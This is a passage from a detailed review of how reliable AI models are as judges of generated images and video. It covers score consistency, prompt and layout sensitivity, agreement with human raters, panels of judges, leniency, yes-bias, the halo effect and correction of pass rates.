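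People don't always repeat their judgements either. Inbasekar and colleagues had seven people compare videos, and one of them, a co-author of the paper, went through all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. Most of the judges in the table are more consistent than that, though choosing between two videos of similar merit may well be harder than saying which image is more colourful.

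Oshima, Miyake and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges repeat their scores in *MultiBanana*. In this benchmark, generators combine up to eight reference images into one picture, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 score the results from 1 to 10. Over three random seeds, the standard errors of the average total scores ranged from 0.0033 to 0.0423. Oshima and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges are self-consistent.

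As with the two runs of Gemini 3 Flash, the evidence concerns averages, each combining two judges, five criteria and at least 390 tasks. If the errors are independent, standard errors of this size are compatible with noise of about 0.8 points in a single image's total score. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard error well, which may be why the standard errors differ by up to a factor of 13. The value of 0.0033 may be so small only because three averages happened to be close together.

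### Harmless changes in wording and rendering

Running the same request again measures only the variation caused by random sampling. A judge at temperature 0 can repeat its scores exactly and still change them when someone fixes a typo in the prompt.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues tested whether a judge repeats its scores when the prompt is paraphrased or given typos or different line breaks. They used a statistical model from educational testing, which treats each version of the prompt as a slightly different exam taken by the same items. They summarised the variation between versions as a standard deviation divided by a mean, and counted anything up to 0.10 as stable. The results are not in points on the rating scale, so they are useful mainly for comparing judges.

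None of the seven judges was stable when scoring the visual quality of generated images with Ku and colleagues' VIEScore. Llama 4 Maverick came closest at 0.17, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o and 1.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was above 1.0 on every image task. Choi and colleagues' text results also include 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes their conclusion that image tasks are much more sensitive to wording than text tasks less clear-cut.

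A more detailed rubric seems to make a judge's repeated scores more consistent. When seven judges rated replies in a text conversation, it reduced the variation for all of them, though by only 0.01 for two. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation for five judges and increased it for two. These gains may not carry over to image sequences, but a detailed rubric has other advantages.

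The closest test for sequences of frames is GridWM-Judge, a benchmark from *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A simulated agent moves through small rooms on a grid, for example to fetch a key and open a door. The judge sees a storyboard of the agent's progress and answers whether the agent reached its goal. The simulator provides the correct answer, so the benchmark doesn't need human ratings.

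The benchmark then changes things that should not affect the verdict. It reverses the display order while keeping the frames numbered, adds visual noise or alters the style, or puts a positive or negative introduction before the question. The flip rate is the share of storyboards whose verdict differs between any of the versions, so it depends on how many versions there are. A judge that says "yes" at random 90% of the time, whatever the presentation, would have a flip rate of 18% with two versions and 27% with three. A flip rate therefore means little without the rate for identical reruns, unless the judge runs without random sampling. Zhang and colleagues turned sampling off where the model allowed it.

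An earlier account of the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, tested 13 judges and described their verdicts as brittle under changes of wording, evidence order and rendering. The later paper reports more cautiously that stability varied between judges, and that the changes sometimes corrected a wrong verdict and sometimes made a right one wrong. But none of the 180 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

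That is weak evidence of stability, because this part of the benchmark has only 18 successful runs by the agent. If each comparison used those 18, a change would have passed the corrected significance threshold only if at least 13 verdicts had flipped in the same direction, so a change that flipped a third of them would have gone undetected.

The effect of layout is easier to see. The judges received the same storyboards either as one combined image or as separate images.

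| Judge (2026) | Successes accepted, combined image | Successes accepted, separate images | Same verdict in both layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 11% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 0% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 scored perfectly for consistency because it rejected nearly everything. The earlier account also found that weaker models were stable because they gave the same verdict almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a similar number of successes in both layouts, but its verdicts on the same storyboard matched only 71% of the time.

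Layout may not be the whole explanation, because the prompts and run conditions also differed somewhat between the two formats. A grid world with coloured keys also looks little like a generated video. The test is still a good reason to fix the layout and wording before scoring, and to rescore a sample with a paraphrased prompt to see how much the scores depend on them.

### Silent updates to a hosted model

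A company can replace a hosted model without changing its name. Inbasekar and colleagues raise this risk for the generators they tested, and they released all their videos so that others could work from the same material. Their judge was also a hosted model, so others may not be able to rescore those videos with the same version of it.

An update to the judge is most harmful when it falls between two sets of scores that someone wants to compare. Veo's average was only 0.05 above Kling's. If a company tested Veo in March and Kling in September, and an update in between raised the judge's scores by 0.1 points, Kling would score higher only because of the update.

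An open-weight judge is the surest protection, because its files stay the same once downloaded. Oshima and colleagues added Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to their two hosted judges for this reason, and it ranked the generators in largely the same order. An open-weight judge may, however, be weaker than a hosted one.

Users of a hosted judge can watch for changes by rescoring a fixed set of clips before each new round. With noise like that of Gemini 3 Flash, the average of 100 scores should shift by about 0.07 between runs, so a shift of more than 0.13 would be a reason to suspect an update. The differences on individual clips also need checking, because an update that made the judge stricter about hands and more lenient about backgrounds could leave the average unchanged. If those differences become clearly larger than they were between two runs on the same day, the older results need rescoring before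 anyone compares them with new ones.

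## Whether judges agree with each other and with people

Scores differ far more between judges from different companies than between two runs of the same judge. Inbasekar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions and frames as Gemini 3 Flash for 120 videos, made by the six generators from 20 of the 50 prompts. On the 1 to 5 scale, Claude's scores averaged 3.12 and Gemini's 4.05. Gemini's overall average differed by only 0.005 between its two runs.

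| Generator | Average, Gemini | Average, Claude | Rating, Gemini | Rating, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 4.28 | 3.25 | 1673 | 1685 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 4.21 | 3.21 | 1605 | 1603 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 4.09 | 3.17 | 1518 | 1579 |
| LTX-2 | 4.08 | 3.17 | 1512 | 1565 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 1405 | 1302 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 3.74 | 2.97 | 1288 | 1266 |

The two judges rank the six generators in the same order by Bradley-Terry rating. Their rankings by average score differ slightly because Claude scored Hunyuan just below Wan 2.1, and the rank correlation falls to 0.886.

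The best and worst generators were 0.54 points apart with Gemini as the judge and 0.30 apart with Claude. A constant offset between the judges would have left this distance unchanged, so Inbasekar and colleagues are only partly right to describe the judges' difference as a constant that cancels when two videos are compared.

Claude's ratings and people's ratings also differ in the gaps between generators. Claude's largest gap, 263 points, is between LTX-2 and Hunyuan, and makes up 63% of the range from its highest-rated generator to its lowest. In the human ratings, the gap between the same two generators is 7% of the range. Claude's ratings therefore seem to form a group of four and a group of two, while people's votes gave a top two, a middle three that includes both LTX-2 and Hunyuan, and a clear last place. With only 20 prompts, some of this could be chance.

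### Agreement on single criteria

Inbasekar and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 on all 300 videos. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the generators matched Gemini's on eight of the 16 criteria, and how far its average score was from Gemini's.

| Criterion | Claude, correlation | Claude, difference | Gemma, correlation | Gemma, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.94 | −1.3 | 0.83 | −0.4 |
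| Semantic adherence | 0.94 | −0.7 | 0.94 | +0.1 |
| Physical mechanics | 0.89 | −0.4 | 0.94 | −0.4 |
| Temporal flickering | 0.66 | −1.3 | 0.94 | +0.1 |
| Scene consistency | 0.54 | −1.3 | 0.94 | −0.9 |
| Human fidelity | 0.49 | −0.8 | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.37 | −1.1 | 0.54 | −0.6 |
| Composition | −0.03 | −1.0 | 0.60 | −0.1 |

With six generators, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. Claude reached that on four of the 16 criteria and Gemma on eight.

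In the clip of the woman and her dog, a new face would be scored under subject consistency, where Claude and Gemini ranked the generators almost identically. The missing window would be scored under scene consistency, where their correlation was only 0.54 and their averages were 3.2 and 4.5. There is no way to tell which judge was more accurate, because the human raters only chose between whole videos and did not score individual criteria.

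The generators are too close on composition for 20 prompts to separate them, so the judges' disagreement is probably mostly noise. Both judges put Wan 2.1 last, but their rankings of the other five generators had a correlation of −0.8. Gemini's composition ranking on these 20 prompts has a correlation of only 0.14 with its own ranking on all 50, which include the same 20. Claude's ranking has a correlation of 0.83 with Gemini's 50-prompt ranking.

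Object permanence is harder to dismiss. Both judges matched Gemini poorly on it, and Gemma had scored all 50 prompts.

Gemma's overall ranking agreed with the human ranking on 12 of the 15 pairs of generators. One of its three errors was placing Kling above Veo by a tenth of a rating point (1613.3 against 1613.2). Reversing those two would have raised Gemma's correlation with the human ranking from 0.77 to 0.83, so the figure is fragile. The other two errors were in the middle group, where Gemma ranked Wan v2.2 below both LTX-2 and Hunyuan.

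### What a perfect ranking of six generators shows

Gemini's correlation of 1.0 with the human ranking is less conclusive than it looks, because 11 of the 15 pairs compare generators from different groups, and those pairs are easy to order. A judge that put every generator in the right group but ordered the generators within each group at random would have a 1 in 12 chance of a perfect ranking. Its correlation with the human ranking would average 0.86 and could never fall below 0.71.

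The reported p-value of 0.0014 is the chance that a random order of six would match (1 in 720). It rules out only random ranking, which makes it a weak test. Inbasekar and colleagues accept that the result shows agreement about the groups but not about the order within them.

Gemini can rank six generators perfectly and still be wrong about more than a third of single human votes. Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights for the 16 criteria on 30 prompts, then used Gemini's scores to predict 1,043 human votes on the other 20. The predictions were right 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on single votes is more useful than the overall ranking for close comparisons. Most people who need a judge face these harder comparisons, such as deciding whether this month's version of a generator is better than last month's.

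### How much people agree

People set a modest standard on this task, as the seven raters' agreement of 66.9% (alpha 0.273) shows.

A simple model shows what that means for a judge. Suppose every pair has one better video and each rater picks it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.669

which gives q = 0.79. Even a perfect judge would then match only 79% of single votes, because the other 21% are mistakes. By the same reasoning, a judge that matches 62.6% of votes picks the better video about 72% of the time, somewhat less often than a typical rater.

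The model is too simple because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that everyone wants the same thing from a video. Raters could not answer "tie", so the instructions told them to choose "slightly better" when they saw no real difference, and about 30% of their votes were "slightly better". Much of the disagreement probably comes from the pairs that received these votes.

Raters seem to have disagreed more because they wanted different things than because they were careless, although the evidence for this rests on one person. The co-author who judged every pair twice made the same choice 89.7% of the time. If everyone had shared that rater's taste and consistency, two raters would have agreed about 90% of the time, but they agreed only 67% of the time.

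Low agreement among people limits how well any judge can match single votes, which is a good reason to compare judges with the pooled votes of several people. It doesn't excuse a judge's mistakes, and we can infer little from it about questions of fact. Two people may reasonably prefer different clips of a woman and her dog, but they should agree on how many windows a house in the clip has.

Training annotators also raises their agreement. For *RoboJudge*, 20 annotators practised on four rounds of 100 generated robot videos, with feedback after each round. The share of identical scores between pairs of annotators on a 1 to 5 scale rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and the share within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%.

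### Checklists and scores for single images

Agreement is much higher on narrow yes-or-no questions. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested generators that combine several reference images into one picture. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a checklist for each task, with questions about the whole picture and about single details. Five people answered 5,924 checklist questions about 800 generated images, and their majority answer served as the reference. Agreement among the five, measured by alpha, was 0.88.

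The last column below shows chance agreement, calculated from the other two columns because the paper does not report it. By the formula for kappa, chance agreement is (observed − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For Gemini-3-Pro, that is (0.853 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.59.

| Judge (2026) | Same answer as people | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.853 | 0.642 | 0.59 |
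| GPT-5.4 | 0.854 | 0.618 | 0.62 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 0.849 | 0.617 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.800 | 0.472 | 0.62 |

Chance agreement of 0.59 is what two raters would reach if each answered "yes" at random about 71% of the time. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would therefore match people on roughly 71% of the questions. Agreement of 85% is good, but only about 14 points above that baseline, and Qwen's 80% is only about nine points above it.

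Zheng and colleagues also had the four judges give ordinary scores to images from the same generators. On most aspects, the judges agreed with one another much more on the checklists. The gain against people looks smaller. Gemini-3-Pro's scores had an alpha of 0.59 with human scores, while its checklist answers had a kappa of 0.64. (The two statistics aren't strictly comparable.)

A checklist could well produce this pattern, because every judge checks the same details. If no question covers the missing window, four judges can agree on every answer and all overlook it. Human auditors found only 37 bad questions among 2,962, but they did not check whether any questions were missing.

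Judges agree most closely with people in *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark tests generators that combine reference images while following visual instructions, such as boxes for the layout and arrows for the direction of light. The judges gave each image six scores out of 10. On 168 images, the average of those scores had these correlations with human ratings.

| Rater | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
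|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Another person | 0.80 | 0.78 |

With 168 images, the 95% range around GPT-5's 0.78 is about 0.71 to 0.83, which is too wide to distinguish GPT-5 from a person or from the other two judges.

The high figures are partly due to the mix of generators. The ten setups that Oshima and colleagues tested had average scores from 3.9 to 7.6, so a judge can get a decent correlation just by giving lower scores to images from weak generators. The same problem arose with the six generators. Measuring the correlation among images from one generator would be a harder test and would probably give a lower figure.

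### Robot videos

*RoboJudge* reports the broadest test on video. It compared 29 existing judges with human scores for 800 generated clips of robots and human hands handling objects. One annotator scored each clip from 1 to 5, another reviewed the scores and an expert set the final scores. The scores covered physical realism and whether the clip carried out the instruction. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the human scores and the share of clips on which it matched the human score exactly.

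| Judge (2026) | Realism, correlation | Realism, same score | Instruction, correlation | Instruction, same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.611 | 24.5% | 0.709 | 34.1% |
| Seed-2.1-Lite | 0.590 | 38.5% | 0.694 | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 33.9% | 0.655 | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.499 | 36.6% | 0.722 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 33.4% | 0.733 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.379 | 22.3% | 0.461 | 34.7% |
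| VideoScore2 | 0.195 | 31.1% | 0.191 | 25.5% |

Most of the judges were better at checking the instruction than the physics, but some of their errors on the instruction were basic. VideoScore2 gave credit for opening a refrigerator whose door stayed closed, and Qwen3-VL-32B reported that a bottle had landed on its target when it had landed beside the target.

Of the 29 judges, Gemini-3.7-Flash had the highest correlation with people's scores on realism, but it gave the same score as people on only 24.5% of clips, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. It put the clips in a sensible order but scored them at the wrong level, so one statistic isn't enough to measure agreement.

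The judge with the best correlation had a mean squared error of 1.95 on realism. Random guessing had an error of 3.35, of which 2 comes from the scatter of the guesses, so answering 3 for every clip would have given an error of about 1.35, lower than the judge's. Where some human scores are available, adjusting a judge's overall level to match them can remove much of this error.

A judge's agreement with people on one kind of video is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. VideoScore2, for example, was trained specifically to judge generated video, but on robot clips its scores had a lower correlation with human ratings than those of most general-purpose models.

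Fine-tuning can make a judge agree much more closely with people. *RoboJudge* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 12,000 similar videos with scores that people had checked. This raised the model's overall correlation with human scores from 0.401 to 0.719, compared with 0.630 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The fine-tuned model gave the same score as people on 47.3% of clips. Most of its lead over Gemini was in scoring how well videos followed the instruction. On realism, its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.645 compared with 0.611.

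### When the checklist misses something

*Whose Values Are Generated?* compared two ways of deciding what judges should look for. Three models judged whether single generated images expressed particular cultural values, such as equality or hierarchy. In the first procedure, the models listed possible evidence from a description of the scene, without seeing any image. In the second, they listed what they saw in the image, such as a teacher leaning towards a pupil who is speaking, and could add to the list later. In both procedures, three models then checked each item against the image and voted.

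The same study found much better agreement with a different procedure on single images. Three models listed visible evidence, such as a teacher leaning in to listen to a pupil, that an image expressed a particular value. They then checked one another's evidence and voted. On 60 images, their verdicts matched the human majority 84.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65.

The two procedures reached opposite conclusions about one value, uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with the unpredictable). The images came out low on it under the first procedure and high under the second, and human review showed that the first had missed relevant evidence. A continuity rubric written before anyone has seen the clip could miss evidence in the same way, so it should let the judge report unexpected faults.

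### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy for a fallible judge is to ask several and take the majority. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make their mistakes on the same clips, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy. If they share their errors on half of the clips and err independently on the rest, the panel is right about 85% of the time.

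Something similar happens when a panel averages scores. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation r, then n judges reduce the noise as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8. No number of judges would ever be worth more than two.

VLM judges are likely to share errors because they train on much of the same material, often shrink images in similar ways, and usually receive the same frames when they serve on a panel. If a dog has an extra leg only in frames that were not sampled, every judge on the panel will miss it. Giving the judges different frames would at least avoid this source of shared error.

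A shared list can cause the same problem. In the first procedure of *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the three voting models could only accept or reject the evidence on a fixed list, so neither they nor a fourth voter with the same list could have made up for what it left out.

Good judges should agree with each other, so agreement is evidence of shared errors only when it is higher than independent errors would produce. If two judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. If they agree on 90%, they are making many of the same mistakes. This check needs human answers for a sample of clips to measure how often each judge is right.

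Related models may also agree more with each other. Across the 16 criteria in WorldJen, the average correlation with Gemini's rankings was 0.81 for Gemma's and 0.70 for Claude's. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so they may share scoring tendencies that Claude lacks. But Gemma's figures come from 50 prompts and Claude's from 20, which could explain the whole difference.

A panel is still useful for finding doubtful cases. If one judge gives the woman's clothing a 5 and another gives it a 2, a person should check the button. Agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right, because all three judges may have missed the button.

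### Preference for related models

A judge might also favour images from its own maker's generators. This would matter a lot, since Google and OpenAI make both popular judges and leading generators.

Zheng and colleagues replaced Gemini-3-Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge and kept the images and checklists the same. GPT-5.4 scored every generator it judged lower than Gemini-3-Pro had. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-1.5 each lost about 2.4 points out of 100, while Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 lost 3.9 and 2.8. OpenAI's generators therefore gained about one point on average relative to Google's with the OpenAI judge.

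Favouritism would produce a difference in that direction, but six generators from other companies lost between 0.6 and 4.1 points, so a one-point difference could easily have another cause. Both judges, including Google's, also ranked GPT-Image-2 first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the effect of model family is small compared with real differences in quality, which seems fair for these models.

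Small effects can still change a close ranking. GPT-Image-1.5 was 1.3 points behind Seedream 5.0 with Gemini as the judge and 0.4 points ahead with GPT-5.4. The human answers can't be used to tell which judge was right, because the people in this study rated no images from OpenAI's generators. Both judges also used checklists written by Gemini-3-Pro, so the test doesn't rule out favouritism introduced through the checklists.

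The WorldJen scores show no sign of Gemini favouring Veo, another Google model. Gemini scored Veo 0.27 points above the average of the other five generators, and Claude scored it 0.16 points above. In both cases, the lead was about half the gap between the judge's scores for the best and worst generators. People also ranked Veo first.

Oshima and colleagues guard against favouritism in VIF-Bench by averaging scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the two judges favour their own makers' images equally, the average is fair between OpenAI and Google but still puts other makers at a disadvantage. For example, if each judge added 0.3 points to its own maker's images, OpenAI's and Google's generators would each gain 0.15 points in the averaged score, while open models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX would gain nothing. Using a judge whose maker has no generator in the comparison is a better way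 to avoid this problem.

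## Leniency and the halo effect

A judge can score every generator too generously even when its maker has no generator in the comparison. If it gives clips an average of 4.4 and people give the same clips 3.0, the gap shows leniency but not its cause. People use "leniency" for at least four different faults.

### Four kinds of leniency

The table shows the background continuity scores that people and three imaginary judges gave to five clips. In clip 2, a window disappears from the house.

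| Clip | People | Judge with a constant shift | Judge that bunches its scores | Judge that overlooks windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

All three judges are lenient on average, but subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each clip shows how they differ. The judge with a constant shift is one point too high on every clip except clip 5, where the human score is already the maximum. The judge that bunches its scores is three points too high on the worst clip, and the gap shrinks to zero on the best. The judge that overlooks windows matches the human scores on four clips and is three points too high on clip 2.

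Subtracting a point corrects most of the constant shift. Stretching the bunched scores helps less, because they don't distinguish clips 1, 2 and 3. Arithmetic on the scores can't recover the missing window.

The fourth fault is a tendency to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. Asking the question both ways exposes it. For clip 2, the two questions could be "Are all the windows still there?" and "Has a window disappeared?" A judge that detects the missing window answers no, then yes. A judge that overlooks it answers yes, then no, which is wrong but consistent. A judge with this tendency answers yes to both.

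*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared model ratings of videos with those of human viewers. Gemini's ratings were lower than people's, averaging 2.66 against 3.51. Qwen's clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for people. Gemini still ordered the videos more like people did than Qwen did, with a correlation of 0.38 against 0.24. The viewers were describing their own reactions, so the study did not test how well the models judge quality.

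### Evidence from images and video

The clearest measurement of how a model judge's ratings differ from people's is for single images. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each image from 14 generators on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same images with a method based on VIEScore. The 1 to 5 ratings were rescaled to 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.06 is about a quarter of a point on the original scale.

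| Criterion | Judge minus people | Correlation, judge and people | Correlation, people and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | −0.07 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Aesthetic quality | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Content coherence | −0.05 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Artifacts | +0.06 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Overall | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The judge was lenient only on artifacts, such as warped edges, extra limbs and garbled text. It was slightly harsh on everything else. These errors nearly cancel in the overall score, so anyone who checked only that score would miss the leniency.

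Artifacts were also the only criterion on which the judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't lower a rank correlation unless it pushed scores against the top of the scale, so the judge was probably missing some flaws as well as scoring generously. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues mention unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts.

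The best evidence for generated video comes from *Physion-Eval*, in which Zhang and colleagues asked 16 untrained viewers and ten VLM judges whether clips looked physically realistic. Some clips were real, and the others were generated and had clear physical glitches. The study measured performance with Youden's J, calculated here as the share of real clips called realistic minus the share of faulty clips called realistic. A judge that calls everything realistic therefore gets 0.

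For clips filmed from outside the action, the viewers' J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% depending on the generator, and the best judge reached 19.1%. For clips seen through the actor's eyes, the viewers' J ranged from 48.4% to 61.8%, and the best judge reached only 9.8%. The judges called nearly all the faulty clips realistic.

The judges may miss the glitches, or they may notice them and still answer "realistic" out of habit. All the judges received the same prompt, so the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Changing the frame sampling and allowing longer reasoning made little difference. In one example, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only a shadow artifact that didn't exist, which would have counted as a success in a simple tally of detected faults.

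*PhysicsLENS* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on 439 generated videos. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Uniform leniency doesn't affect AUC, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.55 on the 320 videos classed as observable when given a standard question about plausibility. It did better when the prompt listed specific errors, such as objects vanishing, floating or passing through one another.

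If a judge improves when only the question changes, it missed some faults because of the prompt, not because it couldn't detect them. This is a good reason to name likely faults in a rubric, as the worked prompt for the woman and her dog does in its line about fastenings, doors and windows.

Cao and colleagues left out the two models that found no errors in any video, so their results for the remaining 16 judges understate how lenient VLMs are.

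### Where the claim about yes-bias comes from

Inbasekar and colleagues claim that models tend to answer "yes", citing the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, in which language models judge chatbots' written answers. That paper can't show how a VLM responds to video. The six ablations Inbasekar and colleagues ran don't test the claim either, because none compares yes-or-no questions with the questions scored from 1 to 5 that replaced them.

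There is direct evidence of the tendency to answer "yes" for still images. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) attributes it to a model's later layers giving too much attention to the system part of the input and too little to the image and the question. Redirecting that attention raised accuracy on pairs of yes-or-no questions by about 60% but had no comparable effect on other questions with two possible answers. The tendency therefore seems to depend on the words "yes" and "no" rather than on having two options.

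The same study gave models AI-generated images that defy common sense, asked whether each scene was normal, and then asked for an explanation. Asking a judge to explain its verdict is a useful check too. If it answers that the house is unchanged but describes three windows in frame 1 and two in frame 2, it detected the fault but gave the wrong verdict.

So the claim is plausible for video but apparently untested. Asking a particular judge the question both ways on a few dozen clips would take little effort and show whether the claim holds for that judge.

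A 1 to 5 scale doesn't remove leniency. Gemini 3 Flash gave all six generators between 4.59 and 4.86 for colour harmony. Without human scores for that criterion, there is no way to know whether the colours were very good or the judge bunched its scores.

### Judges that are too harsh

Judges can also be too harsh. Ianaro and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score image sequences from 1 to 5, and 91% of its scores were 1 or 2. Some low scores were deserved, because many of the sequences had deliberate faults, such as swapped steps or a picture from another recipe. But human scores were spread almost evenly over the scale, which would put about 40% of them at 1 or 2 and their average near 3. Gemini's average would be at most 2.27, even if all its low scores were 2s and all the others were 5s.

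The same model came within 0.02 of people's overall scores in ImagenWorld, so leniency depends on the material and the prompt as well as the model. A correction measured on single images may therefore make the scores for a sequence worse.

Using a harsh judge as the reference also distorts the evaluation of other judges. LLaVA-OneVision's scores, given without explanations, differed from Gemini's by an average of 2.32 points and from people's by 1.33, so it would look much worse than it was if Gemini were the reference. But Ianaro and colleagues point out that any judge that favours the middle of the scale will look closer to people's scores here, whether or not it can tell good sequences from bad.

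Cao and colleagues also compared their 16 judges by "bias", the average error severity that each assigned over all videos and criteria. They split the judges at the median, calling the eight that assigned less error "strict" and the eight that assigned more "lenient", which is the reverse of ordinary usage.

The median split also can't show whether any judge is harsher than people, because it always puts half of the judges on each side. And since the criteria differ between judges, a judge whose criteria cover common errors will tend to have a higher average than one whose criteria cover rare ones.

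Judges that assigned more error also separated good videos from bad ones by a wider margin, partly because a low average severity limits how wide the margin can be. If a judge's average severity is 0.3 and the five human rating levels are equally common, the average for the worst level can't exceed 1.5, even if every other video gets 0. All 16 judges gave the worst videos more error than the best ones.

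The harsher and more lenient halves of the judges had almost the same average correlation with human ratings, so severity did not track agreement with people. Within the lenient half, correlations ranged from 0.163 for GLM-4.6V to 0.422 for Seed-2.0-Lite, both in thinking mode. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, which makes this result less surprising.

Language models whose marks correlate about equally well with human marks can still differ widely in leniency. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark Brazilian school essays out of 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most generous models differed by an average of 219 points.

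### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater lets one overall impression determine scores that should be given separately. Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. In the clip of the woman and her dog, the realistic fur might lead a judge to give 5 for the dog, then 5 for the woman, her clothing and the background, so the four scores would contain only one piece of information.

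High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect. A weak generator may spoil both faces and backgrounds, so even accurate scores for the two would rise and fall together.

JudgeFit uses a more demanding test when it chooses criteria. It compares its regression on the separate scores with one that uses only their average. If the separate scores do no better than their average, they may all reflect one impression. The method prefers the set of criteria with the highest value of

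J = ρ_full + (ρ_full − ρ_halo)

where ρ_full is the correlation with human ratings when the scores are used separately and ρ_halo is the correlation when only their average is used. (This J has nothing to do with Youden's J.) If the two correlations are 0.40 and 0.38, J is 0.42.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the separate scores can add nothing even when there is no halo. If a judge scores four criteria accurately and people weight all four equally in their overall rating, the average is already the best possible predictor. Second, J equals 2ρ_full − ρ_halo, so it can rise just because the average becomes less accurate. If ρ_halo fell from 0.38 to 0.30 while ρ_full stayed at 0.40, J would rise from 0.42 to 0.50 without any gain in agreement with people. The formula is a reasonable way to discourage redundant criteria, but it doesn't measure the strength of a judge's halo effect.

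A more direct test is to remove one button from the clothing in frame 2 of a faultless clip, then score the original and edited versions several times each. The clothing score should fall. If the score for the dog in the same clip also falls by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge shows a halo effect.

The usual way to reduce the halo effect is to ask about each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers text, uses this as its main judging method for that reason. Sunkavalli tested the approach on essays by removing the effects of essay quality and judge severity, then measuring the remaining correlation between a judge's sub-scores. Separate requests halved this correlation, though the test was exploratory and was added to the original plan. The study found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect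 than trained human markers.

Nobody seems to have repeated this with generated video. The worked prompt for the woman and her dog collects four scores in one request, so a halo effect is possible. Using a separate request for each score would mean sending the frames four times. It would be sensible to score about 50 clips both ways first and check whether the scores are less correlated when requested separately.

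### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

When a judge only passes or fails clips, a sample labelled by people can correct for its leniency. Suppose a judge passes 90% of a generator's clips. People label a sample of them, and the judge turns out to have passed 98% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. If θ is the true share of good clips, the passes come from two sources:

0.90 = 0.98θ + 0.60(1 − θ)

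This gives θ = (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.30 / 0.38 = 0.79, so about 79% of the clips are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The general form is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the judge's pass rate, q₁ is the share of good clips it passes and q₀ is the share of bad clips it fails. Here q₀ is 0.40. The denominator is Youden's J again, with a value of 0.38.

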